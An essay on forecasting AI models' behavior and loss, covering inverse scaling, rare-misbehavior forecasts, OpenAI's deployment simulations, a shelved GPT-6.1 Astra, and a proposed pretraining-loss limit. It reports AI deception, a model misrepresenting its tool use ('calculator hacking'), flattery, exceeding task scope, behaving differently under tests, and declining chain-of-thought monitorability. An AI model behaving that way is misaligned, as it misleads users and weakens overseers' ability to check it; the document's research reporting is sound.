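McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, suspected that larger models trained to predict human text would do worse at some tasks because they would be better at reproducing habits that people don't want. They held a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, with a top award of $100,000 for tasks that showed this pattern of larger models doing worse. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won the smallest prize. None won a grand or second prize, partly because the entrants hadn't shown that the failures would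 matter in the real world.

One winning task asked a model to repeat a sentence containing a typo. Small models usually copied the typo, but larger ones tended to correct it. Another task added the word "not" to multiple-choice questions, such as one asking what a beagle is not. Small models guessed, while larger ones did worse than guessing, apparently because they could answer the original question but overlooked the negation.

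In a third task, models had to judge whether a person had been right to take a bet. The prompt contained examples in which good bets had won and bad bets had lost, followed by a bad bet that happened to win. Accuracy fell with size across three GPT-3 models and fell again with GPT-3.5. Anyone extrapolating from that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do even worse, but it answered every question correctly.

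Many of the trends reversed in this way. Other researchers tried the 11 tasks on PaLM, a family of Google models, the largest of which used much more compute than any model in the contest. Performance began to recover on seven of the tasks, though on three of those seven the largest PaLM was still worse than the smallest. One trend reversed in the opposite direction, with models first getting better, and then worse, at following an instruction to ignore any instructions that appeared later in the text. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that researchers may not be able to infer even the direction of a trend in larger models from smaller ones.

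The contest's figure of 11 out of 99 doesn't show how often this happens, because entrants used GPT-3 to search for bad trends. The organizers did check the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so the trends are unlikely to be quirks of one company's training. But most of the tasks tested whether a model could follow an instruction, which is closer to a capability than to a disposition such as honesty.

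Anyone forecasting a model's dispositions also has to account for post-training. Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that models' flattery and the goals they professed changed with both size and training. Larger models were more inclined to repeat a user's opinions. McKenzie and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that a political bias grew with size in models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards the answers people prefer. They also cite evidence that this method reversed an earlier trend, in which larger models had been more likely to repeat common misconceptions. The loss before post-training would not have predicted that the method would improve one trend and worsen another.

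Developers have had four years since then to work on flattery, so the old measurements are weak evidence about current models. Researchers are still finding subtler versions, though. Qureshi, who interviewed Evans in the summer of 2026, describes Evans's recent finding that Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst if the user mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic. Mentioning Google or OpenAI had no such effect. It's hard to imagine anyone predicting this from a scaling curve, or even testing for it without already suspecting something like it.

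*Safetywashing* (Richard Ren and colleagues, 2024) compared models' results on safety benchmarks with their general capability and found that many of the safety scores rose with capability and training compute. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting such gains as progress in safety. A scaling researcher could forecast those scores fairly well, but mostly because the tests measure models' knowledge and reasoning. A forecaster who has predicted only scores of this kind hasn't yet shown any skill at predicting how a model will use its abilities.

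### Forecasting rare behavior in one model

Researchers have had more success with the narrower task of predicting how often an existing model will misbehave when many more people use it. A company may test a model on a few thousand prompts and then release it to users who send billions a day. If one prompt in 100,000 produces dangerous instructions, testing will probably miss a problem that users are likely to encounter.

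Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) approached this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* with a method that closely resembles a scaling law. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling paper, is one of the ten authors.

The researchers begin with a sample of prompts of one kind, such as 1,000 attempts to get instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Even a prompt that the model nearly always refuses has some small probability of producing a harmful answer, and a single answer isn't enough to measure it. The researchers therefore estimate this probability for each prompt, either by generating many answers or by reading the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful text.

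Next they look only at the riskiest prompts, because most of the danger is there. Let $Q(n)$ be the level of risk that one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. It is roughly the risk of the worst prompt to expect among $n$ of them. They found that, for large enough $n$,

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx k\,n^{-\gamma}$$

The constants $k$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting a line to the ten riskiest prompts in the sample, after taking logarithms. The left side is the penalty used in a model's loss, applied here to the harmful answer. As the number of prompts grows, this penalty shrinks along a power law for the riskiest prompt, so the probability of a harmful answer rises.

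As an invented example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 0.01 percent chance of producing the harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.1 percent chance. The penalties are 9.2 and 6.9, so testing ten times as many prompts reduces the penalty by a quarter. If that pattern continues, the penalty will be 5.2 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 3.9 for the worst in 100,000. The researchers would thus forecast chances of 0.6 percent and 2 percent, after testing only 1,000 prompts.

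The researchers tested the method by comparing its forecasts with results from a much larger set of held-back prompts. For dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth 86 percent of the time. Across all sample sizes, including samples of only 100, the figure was 72 percent. Some misses were large enough to bring the average error to a factor of about 50. A simpler statistical method had an average error of a factor of about 250 and usually underestimated the danger, whereas this method underestimated it about a third of the time.

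Jones and colleagues also forecast dispositions of a sort. They gave a Claude model many different system prompts, the standing instructions a business uses to set up an assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports an average error of 0.05 in the predicted probability, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Those averages include easy cases. Developers most need forecasts for questions where no prompt in the test sample had made the bad answer more likely than not. On those questions, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively, a considerably smaller advantage. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open conversation.

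Anthropic compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and estimating how cold it is further down. But the researchers extrapolated at most three orders of magnitude beyond what they had measured, and real use would go much further. They also assumed that later prompts would be of the same kind as earlier ones, although people trying to misuse a model will change their approach when it fails. And the method forecasts only how one model will behave over more use, so researchers have to take new measurements for each new model.

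Kaplan's part in this work gives him some record of predicting behavior, separate from his record of predicting loss. He and his colleagues used their skill at extending curves on a question where they could gather evidence and check their answers. This is a good reason to take Anthropic seriously when it estimates how often a given model will produce a given kind of harmful answer, but only a weak reason to believe anyone's predictions about whether later models will be honest.

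### Forecasting the next release

The most ambitious published forecasts across generations of models come from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) estimated how often new GPT-5-series models would misbehave after release.

The team takes real ChatGPT conversations with the current model, removes identifying information, and cuts each one off just after a user message. The unreleased model writes the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, from sexual content to deceiving the user about which tools it has used. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After the release, the team grades real conversations in the same way and compares the results with the forecast.

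Researchers studied about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases. They finalized their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, but they had improved their software after the model came out, so the predictions weren't quite made in advance. For the earlier models, they worked out afterward what their method would have predicted.

When the frequency of a type of misbehavior changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, covers only some of these types. On those, the new method was right 92 percent of the time and the usual test 54 percent, little better than chance. The usual test's result is discouraging because companies report results from tests of that kind when they describe a new model's safety.

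Predicting the actual rates was harder. The researchers compared their GPT-5.4 forecasts with the usual test and with a simple baseline, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The table shows how often the new method came closer to the actual rates.

| Types of misbehavior | Closer than the usual test | Closer than assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| Rate changed by at least half | 4 of 4 | 8 of 11 |
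| Rate changed by less | 2 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| All | 6 of 9 | 11 of 20 |

The first of the team's three preregistered hypotheses was that the method would forecast more accurately than assuming no change. Over all 20 types, the results didn't support it. Many rates barely changed between the two models, so assuming no change was hard to beat. The method was useful for the rates that did change, which matter most to someone deciding on a release, but a developer doesn't know in advance which rates those will be.

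The researchers' least accurate prediction was for what they call calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of the error to differences between their simulation and the real ChatGPT. They calculate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error for any type of misbehavior would have been a factor of about 2.5, which is encouraging, although correcting known errors would improve any forecast.

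This habit first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team found afterward that an automated search through simulated conversations would have revealed it before that model's release. It was the only significant new kind of misbehavior they knew of in ChatGPT over the whole period, so they have only one example for judging whether the method can catch surprises.

Using real conversations also helps with the problem of models recognizing tests. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own conversations came from tests or ordinary use. It labeled at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of the real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. Recognizing a test when asked is different from behaving better because of it, but the researchers also found that the model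 reasoned about how it was being overseen hundreds of times as often in conventional alignment tests as in real use.

Simulation is harder for agents, which search files, run programs and send requests over many steps. A developer can't run an untested model on real systems to find out whether it damages them. Williams and colleagues took OpenAI employees' coding sessions and had another model imitate the systems' responses, using the original records and a copy of the code. A judge comparing real and imitated sessions mistook the imitation for the real one about half the time, up from 12 percent without those aids. Most of the evidence for the method's accuracy still comes from chat.

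An independent auditor could also make such predictions from public data, but they would be noticeably less accurate than those OpenAI can make with its own. When the team started from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, it correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64 percent of the time. Its estimated rates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when it used OpenAI's recent data.

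Developers can make these predictions only after paying to train the new model, whereas OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss when the main training run had barely begun. A simulation of 1 million conversations will also probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. Jones and colleagues designed their method for such rare failures, but both their method and OpenAI's rely on future prompts resembling past ones. A much more capable model may attract new kinds of request, and neither group has shown that its forecasts would stay accurate if that happened.

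*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trains a model to read one example of another model's written reasoning and predict, for example, whether that model would behave consistently if run again. This forecaster predicted better than a strong model that was simply given the same text, and it also worked on variants in the same model family without further training. Such variants differ less from one another than from a new generation, but these were still forecasts about models the forecaster hadn't seen during training.

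### Forecasting before training

Developers would like to know how a model will behave before they train it. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is possible for fine-tuning, treating the surprise of 2025 as a forecasting problem.

Chen and colleagues produced more than 5,000 forecasting questions from 17 models and 32 datasets. Each question names a model, a set of training examples and a type of failure, such as deception or flattery. The forecaster gives a probability that training the model on those examples will clearly increase that failure. Chen and colleagues then trained the models and measured the results with multiple-choice questions. They kept the five most capable models and some of the datasets for the final test, so forecasters who had learned only from weaker models had to predict how stronger ones would respond to unfamiliar data.

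Leading AI models forecast badly when the researchers simply asked them for predictions. One measure of forecasting skill is how often a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the failure appeared than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 50 percent. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the leading models, scored 65 percent, and some were no better than chance. When a model forecast the effect of training on itself, the results were below chance, so models don't seem to have useful private knowledge of how they will change.

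The researchers' own system scored 80 percent. One model reads the training data and reports patterns of bad conduct. A second step rates how strongly the data pushes toward a particular failure and how broadly it pushes toward misbehavior in general. A simple formula then combines these ratings with how often that failure usually appears and how prone the model was to it before training on that data. The predictions depend almost entirely on the breadth rating, which fits Evans's idea that training changes the assistant's whole character.

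Chen and colleagues also gave a forecaster the results of training weaker models on exactly the same data, which is the nearest equivalent to predicting a large model's loss from small ones. It did worse than the system that read the data. That system had also learned from weaker models, but it had learned what kinds of data cause problems and didn't need to see how this particular data had affected them. Knowing what is in a model's training data may therefore be more useful for predicting its behavior than knowing how weaker models trained on the same data turned out.

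The system is still far from reliable. Its Brier score, a measure of forecast error, was 0.134. The failures appeared in about 22 percent of the test cases, and predicting 22 percent every time would score about 0.17, so the system removes roughly a fifth of the error. When the researchers used its ratings to remove suspicious examples from a real training set, the resulting models usually did better on multiple-choice questions, but a broader audit of the models' conversations found little benefit.

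It also hasn't been tested on a new kind of surprise. The harmful datasets all contain deliberately bad examples, and the researchers knew from earlier work that the bad behavior in such examples can spread beyond them. The list of old bird names contained nothing bad, and it isn't clear that any auditor reading it would have predicted a model with 19th-century opinions. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples is also tiny compared with the months of post-training that produce a commercial model.

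### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. People expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, released in September, especially in handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

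In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) reports that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. It was more prone than earlier models to deceive and to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task. The second tendency is especially concerning in a model whose selling point was working alone.

Three weeks earlier, Pachocki had written that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Nothing suggests that he was wrong, but anyone who predicted from this that the company's next model would improve again would have been proved wrong the same month.

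It would be unfair to count this as a failed forecast by OpenAI, because planning a release isn't the same as predicting that the model will pass its tests, and the company may well have thought failure quite possible. OpenAI found out by training the model and testing it. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment, the 19th-century birdwatcher and the malicious tendencies in Anthropic's internal models in much the same way, by training a model and then examining it. Even the successful forecasts depend on trained models. Jones's method and OpenAI's simulation both need the finished model, and Chen's system had to learn from the results of many training runs before it could predict any.

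So facts about what a model is disposed to do have mostly come from testing, and forecasting has so far been a way of getting more out of the tests. Models can often recognize a test, but that is mainly a reason to doubt good results, so GPT-6.1 Astra's poor ones are fairly believable. (They aren't conclusive, because an artificial test can also provoke bad behavior that would never occur in ordinary use.)

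Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but shouldn't have been the one to make it, because a private company ought not to decide alone whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Outsiders also have trouble judging the company's researchers. They know how the model did because OpenAI told them, but they can't tell whether the people who trained it were surprised. Williams and colleagues recommend that developers publish the rates of misbehavior they expect before a release and the actual rates afterward. If companies also recorded their predictions before running the alignment tests, a shelved model's results would be evidence for or against their researchers' judgment about behavior, as GPT-4's loss once was for their judgment about scale.

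## Can pretraining loss show when a model is becoming dangerous?

Developers can forecast a model's pretraining loss much better than its behavior. A safety rule based on loss would therefore let a company tell, before an expensive training run, whether the new model was likely to reach the rule's threshold. Pachocki proposed such a rule in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22, 2026. Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling paper, replied for Anthropic on December 4 that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. Few people know more about loss than these two, and they disagree about how far it can be trusted to show that a model is becoming dangerous.

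### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki thinks most AI techniques draw on an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a network to predict a huge body of text. If he is right, how well the network predicts is the best single sign of progress. He therefore published the log-perplexity (the same as the loss) of 13 models OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. The figures show how well each model predicted OpenAI's own code after pretraining and before post-training.

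The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model with major mathematical results. Undoing the logarithm gives the geometric average probability that each model assigned to the token that actually came next, which was 37 percent for GPT-3.5, 40 percent for GPT-4 and 47 percent for the recent model. These differences are small for models with such different abilities.

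Pachocki, quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He extrapolated this range from recent progress. At that loss, a model would typically give about a 50 percent probability to the text that actually comes next, though nothing special happens at 50 percent. Pachocki says he doesn't know what the capabilities will be, and that developers may not be testing for them yet.

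He also expects the main ways of checking a model's alignment to get worse as loss falls. He described part of this problem in *An Alien Mind*, and OpenAI has since measured it. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) examines two rough signs that a model will be hard to monitor through its written reasoning: how well it solves problems without writing any reasoning down, and how well it can control what it writes. Lower loss improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase the second. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but they conclude that models will become harder to monitor in this way as they become more intelligent.

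Pachocki proposes a series of common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Companies would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning. Then they would set the next limit.

### The weaknesses he admits

Pachocki names four weaknesses in using pretraining loss, listed in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). Losses are hard to compare between companies. Developers can't tell from a loss figure which dangerous abilities to test for. The figure leaves out progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low the loss can go.

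Davidmanheim says losses are hard to compare across companies because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose one company's model reads a file as 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.76, for a total penalty of 760. Another company's model predicts the same file equally well but reads it as 1,300 tokens. Its average loss is 760 divided by 1,300, or 0.58, so it appears to have passed Pachocki's range even though it is no better. Several OpenAI employees replied, correctly, that it would be easy to adjust for this. One can divide the total penalty by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens. Companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could supply.

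The unknown floor is harder to deal with. The same drop in loss matters more when the loss is already close to the floor. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38 percent of the avoidable loss. If the floor were 0.30, the same drop would remove 13 percent. A limit at 0.70 could therefore represent a large improvement or a modest one.

### A trend that changed speed

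For the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal model that OpenAI had also plotted. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Reducing loss from 0.76 to the range where Pachocki expects new capabilities would take roughly three years at the earlier rate and about five or six months at the later one.

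Anyone who extended the trend line from 2022 through 2025 into 2026 would have been badly wrong about the quantity scaling researchers are famous for predicting. This doesn't refute the 2020 formula, which doesn't include time, but timing matters for Pachocki's plan because researchers trying to build better monitors need to know how long they have.

The size of the change is also uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary, METR estimates the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but notes that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of test text. OpenAI also changed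 how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its chart may not correct for that.

The change may reflect OpenAI catching up all at once after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, as gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on LessWrong. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. If so, the slow years were the exception, and the fast rate may not last either, because it came from a one-time catch-up. Anthropic's figures fit this explanation fairly well. Its loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat, and its acceleration since then is less clear.

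If lower loss reliably brought more ability, ability should also have started rising faster in early 2026. METR found no such speedup in its own capabilities index or in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Megan Kinniment and colleagues at METR suggested on December 5 that models also differ in how well they use a long written answer, including written reasoning. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly moves, and OpenAI's models have relied on it to different degrees over time. This is only a hypothesis, and the indexes may also miss something, because benchmarks may not measure an ability such as proving a famous conjecture.

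### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that the industry needs shared measures. He says he wants to avoid AI systems improving their successors without human oversight. But he had three objections to limiting loss.

The most important limitation is that pretraining loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's reply, gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score in those figures is a version of the Epoch index.

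| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Epoch's index. The most capable models have recently gained about 16.6 points a year, so the difference equals about 16 months of progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used to teach o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so ranking the two by loss would give the wrong order.

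Epoch AI's own scores of 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3 are close enough that the choice of figures doesn't matter here. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet follow the same pattern, with nearly equal losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also objects that a company can change its loss without changing much else, by adjusting the mix of training data or the format of the test. Developers normally want a low loss, but under a limit on how low it could go, they would want a high one, and making a model look worse is easy. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its loss becomes infinite as soon as a Z appears in the test text, though the model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick, but would find it harder to judge a company that changed its training objective for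 reasons that might be legitimate. Davidmanheim still thinks loss would be harder to manipulate than most other measures, unless a company deliberately sabotaged it.

His remaining objection is that a limit on loss would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The study by Wang and colleagues gives this some support, since reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Pachocki has also warned that rewarding a model for long enough on very hard objectives can distort its good intentions. A company that stopped at 0.76 and put all its effort into reinforcement learning would do more of the kind of training he warned about.

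Kaplan's scaling record gives him authority on the first objection, which concerns what loss measures. He is also arguing against giving loss a central role, even though his work on it made him famous, so it is harder to suspect him of overvaluing that work. However, his company competes with OpenAI and might prefer different limits for that reason. His scaling record is much less relevant to whether reinforcement learning is the more dangerous way to improve a model. Answering that question requires evidence such as OpenAI's monitoring study.

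Anthropic would rather use several measures, covering a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The last two are much more closely related to the danger than loss is, but they are harder to measure, and nobody has a record of forecasting them from small models. Because companies can predict loss, they have good reason to track it alongside these more relevant measures.

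### How much a limit would slow progress

OpenAI's history shows how little a limit on pretraining loss could do by itself. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to let loss fall below 0.87, the limit would have allowed GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2, so it would have had almost no effect during the years when OpenAI's models learned to reason at length.

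Ivanov tried to estimate the effect more generally, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He fitted a simple equation that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its release date and the loss of its pretrained base model. The equation accounts for 90 percent of the variation in scores. With loss held constant, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall.

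The ratio is 52 percent, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 percent. If the ratio is similar at the leading companies, freezing loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov measured loss separately on web pages, code and a mixture of other text, and the result hardly changed. This partly answers another criticism of OpenAI's chart, that OpenAI's recent models may predict code better simply because they trained on more of it.

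Ivanov cautions that his estimate may not apply to closed models, or to a world with a limit on loss, where companies would put more effort into everything the limit didn't cover. The estimate also leaves out the jump from ordinary models to reasoning models, because all 19 models in it were reasoning models. OpenAI gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 in about eleven months with almost no change in loss, more than three times Ivanov's yearly rate. Another invention of that size would make a limit on loss much weaker than he estimates.

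Larsen and colleagues see a different problem. Researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit prevented them from using those methods in full. If a company later broke the agreement, or someone stole the methods, models could improve very quickly. Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build still smarter systems.

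They still support the proposal if a reasonable third party enforces it. They think AI is already moving too fast for alignment, security and society, so almost any real limit would help, and companies could improve a flawed one later. This position is sensible, but it doesn't depend on loss being a good measure of danger. Someone who thought the current pace was acceptable would need much stronger evidence that a particular loss was the right place to stop.

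### Warning and reassurance

Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that superhuman AI could destroy humanity, as saying of OpenAI's chart that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Taken literally, this is too strong, because OpenAI forecast GPT-4's score on some programming problems. But people at OpenAI had made a similar admission before Pachocki did. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, quotes its developers as saying that they can predict the test loss and that lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways".

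This ignorance is much less damaging if loss is only a reason for caution. Companies can decide that a model deserves more testing without knowing what it will be able to do. They need only a rough connection between lower loss and greater danger, which exists because lower loss tends to make models stronger and harder to monitor. If the connection turns out to be weaker than expected, companies will have lost some time and run some unnecessary tests.

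Loss must be far more strongly connected to danger to show that a model is safe than to justify examining it more closely. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a loss below the limit and 20 of those are dangerous, while 90 of the 900 models above the limit are dangerous. A model below the limit is twice as likely to be dangerous as one above it, which is a good reason to examine it more closely. But learning that a model is above the limit lowers its chance of being dangerous only from 11 percent, the rate for all the models, to 10 percent, and 90 of the 110 dangerous models are above the limit.

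The real connection between pretraining loss and ability is probably weak in the same way, since models with nearly the same loss can differ in ability by more than a year's progress. The connection between loss and dispositions is even weaker. Betley and his colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and it became misaligned, but its original pretraining loss was exactly the same as the ordinary GPT-4o's, so no limit on pretraining loss could distinguish the two models.

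Under Pachocki's plan, a company that reaches the limit has to show better monitoring before it continues, so the evidence that it is safe to continue would come from the monitoring milestone rather than from loss. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that researchers are unlikely to find a way soon. Skill at forecasting loss would help a company predict when it will reach the limit, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether a new monitor is good enough.

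In practice, companies might treat a warning line as proof that a model is safe. A company whose next model is forecast to stay at 0.72 could truthfully announce that the model is within the agreed limit, and the public might conclude that it is safe. Larsen and colleagues consider the related risk that a limit on loss would crowd out other measures, but judge that the benefit of having any real standard probably outweighs it. That depends on companies continuing to test the models that stay within the limit.

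## Does building the models give researchers a separate claim to be believed?

Kaplan and Pachocki would be worth hearing on AI behavior even if neither had ever forecast a model's loss. They lead research at companies that train the most advanced models, and people in their position see how a model behaves months before the public does. A supporter could accept that scaling forecasts reveal little about behavior but still argue that these researchers are credible because they build the models.

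Amodei made a version of this argument in January, when he called people who don't build AI systems "wildly miscalibrated". He thinks a model's behavior is especially hard to predict when it depends on how the model generalizes from millions of training environments.

His argument can be made stronger. People who train models see the failed runs that nobody publishes, the odd behaviors that later training removed, and the models that the company never releases. They can read a model's raw reasoning, change its training data, and find out within days whether its behavior changed as they expected. Outside critics see only a small, tidy selection of this. Most of us would trust a nurse with ten years on a ward over a brilliant epidemiologist about how the patients there are doing, even if the nurse had never forecast an epidemic.

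This reply combines three claims: people learn from practice how often neat theories fail, insiders have evidence nobody else has, and no other group has a better record. Some of these claims are much better supported than others.

### What practice teaches

Neat theories about models often fail, which is a reason to doubt the optimists' theories as well as the pessimists'. If nine in ten plausible theories about how a model will generalize turn out to be wrong, then the theory that training makes models seek power is unlikely at the outset, and so is the theory that training on a written constitution keeps them honest. People who build models can't work out which theory will succeed just from having watched many others fail.

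Amodei says that danger doesn't depend on any specific story, and that it is enough for models to be intelligent, coherent, able to act independently and hard to control. He adds that a problem could arise in training and not show up in tests or small-scale use. If builders' experience supports anything here, it supports this worry at least as well as it supports his view that the odds are good.

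Anthropic argues from experience more formally in its assessment of the dangers of its own models. One claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment unlikely in the current ones. That is a sensible inference if the new models resemble the old. But the company also lists, as a limitation, that models' propensities might change suddenly with scale, and in that case experience with earlier models would be a poor guide. (Anthropic doesn't rely on experience alone. It also argues from its alignment tests and from experiments with deliberately bad training.)

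Experience building models doesn't even make people reliable judges of their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Anthropic employees voted by emoji in informal Slack polls on how much the company's best internal model sped them up. The average answer was about 12 times. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The figures measure different things, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run. But anyone who judged the company's progress by how fast the work felt would have greatly overestimated it.

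METR (2026) had raised a similar problem in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report. It found that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because earlier research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts another of the company's productivity figures. Anthropic itself is sometimes careful about such figures. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were producing eight times as much code as in earlier years, but calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity.

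### Evidence that only insiders have

The claim about private evidence is much stronger. In May 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reviewed the data then available and concluded it was too early to tell. As late as November, someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic's Mythos had been a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that this argument fails once the chart includes the unreleased models, which Anthropic's researchers could see all along.

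The best evidence is often the hardest to publish, which is a problem for people who don't build the models. Anthropic, for example, relied on interviews with the people who had made the advances when it attributed the gains in Mythos to human research rather than to help from AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company calling this its most direct evidence and also the evidence it is "least able to substantiate publicly".

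One remedy is to let outsiders examine a company's systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the goal of evaluators understanding those systems as well as the company does. The most thorough attempt so far, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

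METR concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at roughly double the rate of an earlier period, which ran from March 2024 to October 2025. It added that a figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have been surprising. Readers can examine part of the evidence. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

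METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so readers can't examine it. The redacted material included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvement, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling paper and is now Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions for the same reason but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check.

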